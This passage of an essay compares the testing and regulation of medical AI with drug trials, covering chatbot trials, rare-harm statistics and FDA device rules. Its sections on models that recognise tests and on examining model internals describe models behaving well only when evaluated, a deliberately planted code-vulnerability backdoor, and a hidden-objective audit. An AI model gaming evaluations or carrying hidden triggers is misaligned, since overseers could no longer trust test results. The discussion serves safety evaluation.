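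The usual reply is to use the accuracy for the narrowest group that testers have tested separately. For women with implants that is 60%, so the doctor should look for other evidence. But testers have to know that implants matter before they test those women separately, and every patient belongs to countless groups that nobody has tested. Psychiatrists use their knowledge of causes to decide which patients on lithium to watch, and an explanation of what a classifier responds to could likewise help testers decide which groups to test next. Explanations would then be useful during development and auditing, but they wouldn't have to accompany every result. If nobody has tested the classifier on women with implants, the 95% figure gives a doctor little reason to trust it for one of them, and a heat map on her mammogram would not make up for the missing test.

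## What a trial of a general-purpose model can show

A mammogram classifier has one task, so testers can at least list the kinds of women it might fail. People use a large language model for tasks as different as asking about a child's rash and drafting a will, and its maker cannot know in advance what they will type. Premise 4 can cover such models only if researchers can test them to a standard comparable with the one for drugs, and a drug trial fixes several things that vary when people use a language model.

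### The parts of a drug trial

| | Trial of lithium for mania | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | One salt, the same in every tablet | A set of weights, whose outputs also depend on instructions, settings and tools, and which the maker replaces every few months |
| Dose | Milligrams a day, adjusted by blood tests | No clear counterpart |
| Indication | Mania | Whatever the user asks about |
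| Comparison | A placebo or another drug | A search engine, a doctor, a friend or nothing |
| Endpoint | Symptoms of mania, or relapse | Different for every use |
| Harms to watch for | Poisoning, kidney and thyroid damage | No agreed list |

Dose is the hardest of these to apply to a general-purpose model. Pharmacologists raise the dose of a drug step by step to find where the benefit levels off and where poisoning begins. Although nobody prescribes how long a user may talk to a model, conversation length may be the nearest equivalent, since OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

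The lack of a standard list of harms to test for matters most for safety. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how likely it is. Testers who try to provoke bad outputs from general-purpose AI are limited to what they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of banks before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

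A company can supply most of what a trial of a general-purpose model lacks by building the model into a product with one use. It can fix the version, write permanent instructions, and choose the patients and the outcome to measure, and researchers can then run an ordinary trial. That trial provides evidence about the product, but little evidence about the same model in an app for depressed teenagers, where the users, the likely mistakes and the consequences are all different.

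Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, for purposes that the trials didn't test. But what they know about lithium's effect on the kidneys still applies, because the kidneys clear the drug in the same way whatever the diagnosis. Some knowledge about a model also carries over to new uses. If it often invents facts about medicines, it probably invents facts about inheritance law. But nobody can calculate from its record with medicines how often it will do so, or how badly this will harm someone who relies on a will it helped write.

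### When members of the public use a chatbot

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, whereas a tablet works the same way however the patient describes the illness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from Oxford, measured how much this matters. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about a person with symptoms at home, revising them until they agreed on the right response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario should bring to mind.

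The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, deciding what to do and naming the conditions behind the decision. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
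|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 scenarios. In conversation with participants it named one in about 66, and at most 34 of every 100 participants then named one themselves. So roughly 30 correct answers were lost because of what people told the model, and at least another 30 because of what they took from its replies. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as those using one, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing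 how to respond.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The models also gave different answers to similar messages. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. On average the models suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

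Exam scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded with the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to real people's.

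The participants were not ill, and earned £2.25 each for reading about someone else's symptoms. A person with a terrible headache would know more about it than a paragraph could convey and would probably try harder, so the exact percentages may not apply to real patients. But the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores is so large that a developer cannot rely on examination results to claim that a chatbot helps patients, just as a drug company cannot rely on test-tube results to claim that a drug does.

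### When doctors use one

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 50 American physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases from real patients. Graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

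The difference between the two groups of physicians had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. It also notes that nobody tested the proposed reasons why the physicians gained so little, such as poor prompting or attachment to a first impression. The 92% also needs some caution because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, and other clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, which is a large part of a diagnostician's job.

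The same model did help with a different task. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial, which ran until April 2024, in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to treat a patient and which tests to order. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. Both trials were sound within their scope, but neither result could have been predicted from the other, which makes it hard to settle with one trial whether a general-purpose model "works" for doctors.

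In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a bigger gain in accuracy, but also a new danger that physicians would abandon correct answers. They built a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians, nearly all fully trained, answered 16 questions each, then saw the program's answers with their sources and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

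The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so a second look may explain part of the gain. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the program, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. Citations are a kind of explanation that a doctor can check, and they still made wrong advice more persuasive.

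### Trials with real patients

The closest thing so far to a lithium trial for a general-purpose model took place in Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training. The company built GPT-4o into its electronic records. As the officer types, the model compares the notes with Kenyan guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this tool that ran from April to July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first trials of generative AI to measure what happens to patients.

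The researchers randomly assigned officers instead of patients. They phoned patients after three days and again after fourteen. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more advanced care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
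| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |

The officers with the tool had slightly more treatment failures, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times those in the other group. The direction probably changed because randomising officers left patients from each clinic unevenly split between the groups. One clinic provided 1,088 of the patients seen with the tool and 401 of the others. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and a reader could easily miss that the raw count was higher with the tool.

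The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a program that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, about 14 times as many as this one enrolled. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so there is little room for any tool to improve the average result. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question what the main outcome should be when testing a general-purpose technology in a field as broad as primary care. A trial of lithium doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it has the same illness.

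The trial's ratings of quality of care are an imperfect substitute, because they judge what the officer wrote. A model that comments on notes can improve the notes without improving the care. Kenyan family doctors who did not treat the patients rated 2,000 of the trial's records, and the odds that they would judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher when the officer had the tool. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics also found fewer errors.

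*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria in early 2025. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then saw the same patient, gave the actual treatment, and later compared the two plans, in most cases without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection showed that the revised plans did not catch a significantly greater share of these conditions. The model's suggestions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice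 of tests and drugs as towards it.

Other trials have measured outcomes that are easier to change, such as the length of a consultation. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) reviews a Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues with 2,138 patients at two hospitals. Some patients described their symptoms to a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, which wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations took 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4. Basu points out that these patients had spent time on the chatbot, that the trial had no safety endpoint, and that nobody knows whether shortening such a short appointment is good for the patient.

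### Results that arrive after the model has gone

None of these studies tested a model that is current now.

| Study | Model | When people used it | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Late 2023 | GPT-4o (May 2024), then GPT-5 and GPT-6 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | GPT-5 (August 2025), Llama 4 (April 2025), Command A (March 2025) |
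| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | GPT-5 (August 2025), then GPT-6 |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same week that *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford study. By December 2026 its strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer models know more medicine and reason better. OpenAI reported that o3, a model from early 2025, already scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of medical conversations.

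The Oxford result is a reason not to rely on better test scores alone, because GPT-4o could already answer most of the scenarios correctly and people using it still went away without the answers. It does not show that today's chatbots are useless to patients. A newer model might help by asking more questions, as a doctor does. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between what the model can do and what people get from it. Nobody can settle this without testing new models with people.

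Researchers can test new models much faster on simulated patients than on real ones. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), four standalone models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, each worked through 150 invented consultations in Polish in two days of August 2026. Testing this fast can keep up with new model versions, but the Oxford study found that results with simulated patients poorly predicted how real patients would fare.

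Running the old and new versions on the same stored cases works for mammograms and for a tool like Penda's, which comments on a note that somebody has already written. It doesn't work for a conversation, because if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the stored record doesn't contain the patient's answer. Each new version of a chatbot therefore needs new people to talk to it, at least for a while.

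### The arithmetic of rare harms

In October 2026, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* reported a first clinical study of a Google chatbot. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the patients talked to it up to five days before an appointment at a Boston clinic, and its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every conversation and corrected or added to as many as six, but never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance.

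No safety stops in 98 conversations sounds reassuring, and it does rule out a very dangerous chatbot. To see how much more it rules out, let *p* be the probability that a conversation goes dangerously wrong. If conversations are independent, the probability that none of *n* goes wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

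which gives, when *n* is large, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 98 conversations the upper limit is about 3%, or one dangerous conversation in every 33.

| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3% | 30 million |
| 4,693 | 0.064% | 640,000 |
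| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A billion uses is a realistic number, since people were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. The second row is the Kenyan group with the tool, in which reviewers attributed no serious event to it. The limit of 640,000 for this group is too low, because patients of the same officer are not independent. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that this would reduce the information in their sample by a factor of 1.5, which would raise the limit to about 960,000. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial gives little information about rare harms.

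The rule of three also applies to drug trials. Bromfenac, a painkiller, went on sale in the United States in 1997 and came off the market the following year, after several patients died of liver failure or needed transplants. The risk was roughly one in 20,000, so a trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Regulators accept that trials miss such harms and rely on doctors to report them later. So the rule of three alone is not a reason to reject the comparison between models and drugs.

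Models even have an advantage, because a developer can run a million tests without hurting anyone. But someone has to judge the answers, and a physician who spent two minutes on each would need about 33,000 hours, or more than sixteen years of full-time work. Developers therefore use other models as judges. If the judge misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is a much less safe assumption for a general-purpose model than for a drug. Suppose a model passed 10,000 tests, all in English, French and Spanish, but 1% of real conversations are in other languages. In a billion uses, the tests would set no upper limit on failures in 10 million conversations. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA thinks that testing every conceivable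 input may be unreasonable.

Some users also look for failures on purpose. By the rule of three, if the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 varied attempts to get dangerous instructions has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then post the wording online for others to copy. Nobody can do the same with a drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, because they can't search for that patient and then reproduce the reaction in everyone else.

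### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run cleanly only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Inspectors could not have discovered this by repeating the official test.

Lithium has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, although patients and doctors may behave differently when they know they are being watched. A language model's output, by contrast, depends on everything in its input, including any signs that the situation is artificial. Test questions often have tidy wording, invented company names and implausibly convenient opportunities to cheat. A model can learn to respond to such signs during training without anyone programming it to, much as Zech's pneumonia networks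 learned to respond to the hospital's metal marker.

Research in 2025 found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of both and asked them which was which. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.92 for people. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's reasoning models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found evidence that the awareness was part of the cause. The same month Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked with recognising tests in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

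The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large international group of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Around the same time, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence either way. These experiments were mostly about deception and rule-breaking, not medical advice, and a program that comments on clinical notes gives less reason for concern than a model that can act without supervision.

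Recognition weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises a share *d* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Only *n*(1 − *d*) tests then carry any information about real use, so the upper limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *d*)]

If the model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, the limit rises from 300,000 failures per billion uses to 3 million. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The clean record can't be used to estimate *d*, because a model that recognises every test produces the same results as a safe one.

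### Examining the inside of a model

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in his 2023 essay *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that tests of behaviour can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but are much weaker evidence that it would not choose to do it. A capable model with harmful aims would have a reason to pass. Hubinger proposed that developers should also have to demonstrate that they understand their models well enough to know why the models behave as they do. He did not want to prescribe a method, but one option he gave was to have developers predict how a model would behave in new kinds of situation.

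Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model recognises tests and behaves well only in them, and a 99% chance that it is safe. Either kind of model would pass all of 10,000 tests, so after it passes them the chance that it is the unsafe kind is still 1%. Only evidence that would differ between the two kinds can change that chance, such as evidence about the model's internal calculation. Nothing in the usual form of the black-box medicine argument resolves this problem. Premise 2, that tests are more reliable than theories of mechanism, is true of drugs partly because a drug does not respond to being tested.

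In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a model with such a hidden fault by training it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate weaknesses when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have found it. Anthropic researchers then used a simple statistical detector on the model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when it was about to write the bad code. But the fault had been planted deliberately, and one that arose naturally in training might be harder to detect this way.

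A 2025 exercise at Anthropic was closer to a real inspection. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an outside tester usually does, and failed. The successful teams examined the training data and the model's behaviour as well as its internals, so the result is clearer evidence for giving inspectors wider access than for any one method.

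One reply is that better trials can solve the problem without anyone examining the model's internal workings. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o read the kind of notes it would read in normal use, so there was no artificial test for it to recognise. In late 2025, OpenAI described a cheaper version of this idea, rerunning real, anonymised conversations with a new model before release. Field trials are probably the best protection for ordinary medical uses. But they can't detect harms too rare to appear in them, and nobody could run one to test for harms too serious to risk, such as a model helping a poisoner. A model might also behave well in every ordinary conversation and badly only after gaining access to something valuable, such as a hospital's entire computer system.

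Monitoring after release covers far more cases than any trial, and medicine depends on it too. Monitoring revealed the liver damage caused by bromfenac because liver failure is conspicuous and doctors know to report it. If someone with a haemorrhage follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room and dies, the death may never be recorded as a failure of the chatbot. Monitoring also detects a harm only after someone has suffered it. This is tolerable when harms affect one patient at a time, but much less so if a single failure could affect thousands of people.

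Examining a model's internals also has serious limits. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly applied these methods to small models. In March 2025, Anthropic traced the steps behind some outputs of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The same month, a Google DeepMind team found that a popular technique for splitting a model's activity into meaningful parts was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler detector. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, has argued that these methods will not reliably reveal a deceptive model and should be one safeguard among several.

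An inspector who finds nothing suspicious inside a model may have missed a problem, just as a tester who sees no failures may have asked the wrong questions. If developers had to predict in writing how a model would behave in a hundred new situations, other people could at least count how many predictions were right. But those situations would also be tests, and the model might recognise them as tests and behave differently.

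## How far medical-style approval carries over

An American doctor who prescribes lithium relies on more than clinical trials. FDA staff have checked the evidence and agreed on the wording of the label, inspectors visit the factories, doctors report harms, and the agency can take a drug off the market. These safeguards are much of the reason anyone can trust a trial that the manufacturer paid for, but people who compare AI with drugs usually mention only the trials. Medical AI has weaker versions of these safeguards, and general-purpose models have only fragments of them.

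### Clearance by similarity

The FDA treats most software with a medical purpose as a device, and the evidence it requires depends on the route to market. High-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, the route most like drug approval. Lower-risk devices of a new kind can use the De Novo process, as the 2018 retinopathy program did. If something similar is already on sale, a company can use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the predicate.

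Almost every AI device takes the 510(k) route. John Lin and colleagues, in their 2025 review *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 668 of these clearances among 691 devices, along with 20 De Novo authorisations and three premarket approvals. The FDA's public summaries described a randomised trial for six of the 691, or 0.9%. (The review gives 1.6%, which is the share of the 368 summaries that described any study.)

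Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 1,357 devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Researchers had tested three of the devices on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. According to HealthDay (2026), 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial.

The count may be slightly low, because the team used automated searches to find published studies. Many devices also don't need such a trial. A program that measures a heart chamber as accurately as a technician gives doctors a number they already know how to use. But this reasoning doesn't apply to programs that find disease doctors would have missed, and the 510(k) route doesn't reliably separate the two kinds.

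AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a proposal to require a prospective study of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of 2,000 or more afterwards. Studies of that size could check accuracy in ordinary clinics but would seldom detect a change in deaths, since the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial barely detected one with nearly 16,000 patients.

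Clearance by similarity can also let standards slip gradually. Suppose a new classifier counts as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. Five clearances in a row, each using the previous device as the predicate, could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%, although reviewers may notice and object. A placebo-controlled drug trial prevents this because the placebo doesn't get worse over time.

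Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Dai told Healthcare Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial, but that alone means little because hardly any AI devices have. Devices validated on old records or new patients did have fewer recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices, with more recalls among those that lacked information on clinical studies. Neither result proves that testing prevents recalls, because companies that test carefully may also write better software. A recall may also only mean a software correction.

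### Software that can skip review

In 2016 Congress took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. The agency's current interpretation is in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The law firm Covington lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional, which rules out advice to patients. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

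Suppose two programs recommend drugs from a patient's record. One shows the guideline and blood results behind each recommendation, and the other, an opaque network, gives only the drug's name. The first can go on sale without the FDA testing whether its advice is accurate. The second has to go through device review, even if it has done better in trials. London would accept the second program without an explanation if its accuracy were proven, but this law exempts only the first from review, because it shows the basis for its recommendations.

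Congress had a sensible reason for the exemption. A doctor who can see the reasoning is in much the same position as one reading a textbook, and the FDA doesn't approve textbooks. But the exemption assumes that doctors will notice bad advice when they can see its basis, and the experiments give little support for that. In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, citations made wrong advice more persuasive.

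The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under its 2026 guidance, it will not enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, though Covington points out that the agency doesn't explain how a developer should decide when that is the case. Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a doctor in a hurry cannot review the basis for its advice. The advice should also come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines.

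Explainable tools have a real but limited advantage. A mammogram classifier would still need clearance even if anyone could follow its reasoning, because it reads an image. A points chart for sepsis would also need clearance if it was meant for emergencies. Language models are harder to judge because they can add citations and reasons to every answer, and these may look like the basis of the recommendation even when they aren't. Covington notes that the guidance never mentions AI, so developers cannot tell whether the FDA would accept such reasons.

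The European Union's AI Act requires transparency as well as testing. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that hospitals can interpret the output, and must disclose the systems' accuracy and known limits. High-risk systems include most AI that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. Under the timetable agreed in 2026, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

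### Agreeing updates in advance

If every new version of a program needed its own clearance, hospitals would be stuck with old software, but if no new version did, they would soon be using software that differed from what the FDA had cleared. The FDA's compromise is the *predetermined change control plan*. A company applying for clearance describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as the intended use stays the same.

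A company might plan to retrain its mammogram classifier twice a year on images from new scanners. It would test each new version on 10,000 stored mammograms never used for training, and release it only if it did at least as well as the current version. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

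Plans like this deal with much of the problem of changing software, but the tests can wear out. Suppose engineers try 20 new versions, none of them really better than the old one, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Drug companies face the same temptation, so regulators make them name their main outcome before a trial begins. A software company can guard against it by limiting the number of attempts or testing the chosen version on new images.

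A plan also depends on the company controlling the changes. A device built on someone else's language model can change when the supplier updates that model, perhaps without telling anyone.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre addressed these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The agency also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

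Software is usually tested on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but this may be impractical when users can type anything. Medical schools likewise don't test students on every patient they might meet. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's alternative, a "competency-based approach" inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are evaluated.

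How much evidence a company needs would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, each rated on a scale. The scale for independence runs from giving information, to directing someone to do something, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), published by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples.

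| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Says whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move an output down the first scale. Sending everyone to hospital, or no one, would count as a failure. The law firm WSGR notes that even a plain measurement could count as risky if the user cannot judge whether it is right. The FDA would therefore treat opacity as one reason to want more evidence, but would not require an explanation. This seems a better rule than the all-or-nothing exemption for decision support.

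Testing before release would have two parts. The first, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would use many tests outside the clinic to measure up to ten skills, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving the same advice when a patient rewords the question. Software that carries out tasks by itself would also have to notice when one of its tools had failed, and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. Companies would test the finished product that patients or doctors use, which is important because people using GPT-4o in the Oxford study did much worse than GPT-4o did alone.

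The second part, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. A company could run the product on real patients' stored data, or run it in a clinic while hiding its outputs from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did with a sepsis model. It could have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the product handles real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised one, which the FDA says may not be necessary in every case. WSGR says the agency is also asking whether to judge the doctor and the software as a team, and whether to compare the result with the care patients would otherwise get. None of the five forms would show that patients do better without that comparison to existing care.

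### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) in return for closer monitoring. Companies would rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations, and software would be used to detect declining performance.

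Innolitics, which would gain from cheaper applications, argues strongly for trading study before release for monitoring afterward. It says that an early study covers only one version and one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring continues as the product changes. Innolitics is right about the weakness of a single early study, but monitoring works only if someone does enough of it, which is more than people might expect.

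Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, and an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from one in 1,000 to two. Patients then get 100 more dangerous answers every month. If clinicians review 500 conversations a month, they can expect to find one dangerous answer every two months before the update and one a month after it, which is hard to tell from chance. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance, they would need to read about

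(1.96√0.001 + 1.28√0.002)² / 0.001² ≈ 14,000

conversations, which would take them more than two years. At two minutes each, three full-time physicians could read that many in a month. The exchange could therefore be a good one, but only if the FDA sets the sample size as carefully as it would for a trial and makes companies keep to it.

Experience with drugs is not encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Their makers had promised 85 further studies, but by 2013 they had completed only 26 and submitted another eight for review. Once a product is on sale, a company has less reason to finish its studies quickly. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the device centre has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier data, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so.

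Patients, doctors and companies also disagree about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that an earlier FDA request for comment on AI performance after release drew more than 100 responses, in which patients wanted stronger reporting and industry groups opposed universal requirements. If companies faced lighter testing before release and also avoided duties afterwards, patients would be worse off than under the present rules.

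### What the comments said

The August paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two scales in principle. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it complains that companies cannot tell where informing a patient ends and directing one begins, so two firms could rate similar products differently. It also worries that, with sharp boundaries, a company might design a product to stay just below a threshold without making it any safer.

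The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability like a person's. It would prefer companies to show how the product performs on particular tasks for a stated use. Although this objection comes from industry, it is close to London's condition that regulators should limit a system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. It is probably the best objection to the paper, since good performance in one area is weaker evidence of good performance in another for a model than for a doctor.

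*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because makers are best placed to assess them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for checks device makers already do. She says the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do.

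So far the FDA has mostly avoided the hardest features of generative AI. MedTech Dive has reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics describes a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only over whether this counts as a regulated use of generative AI.

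### Licensing software like a doctor

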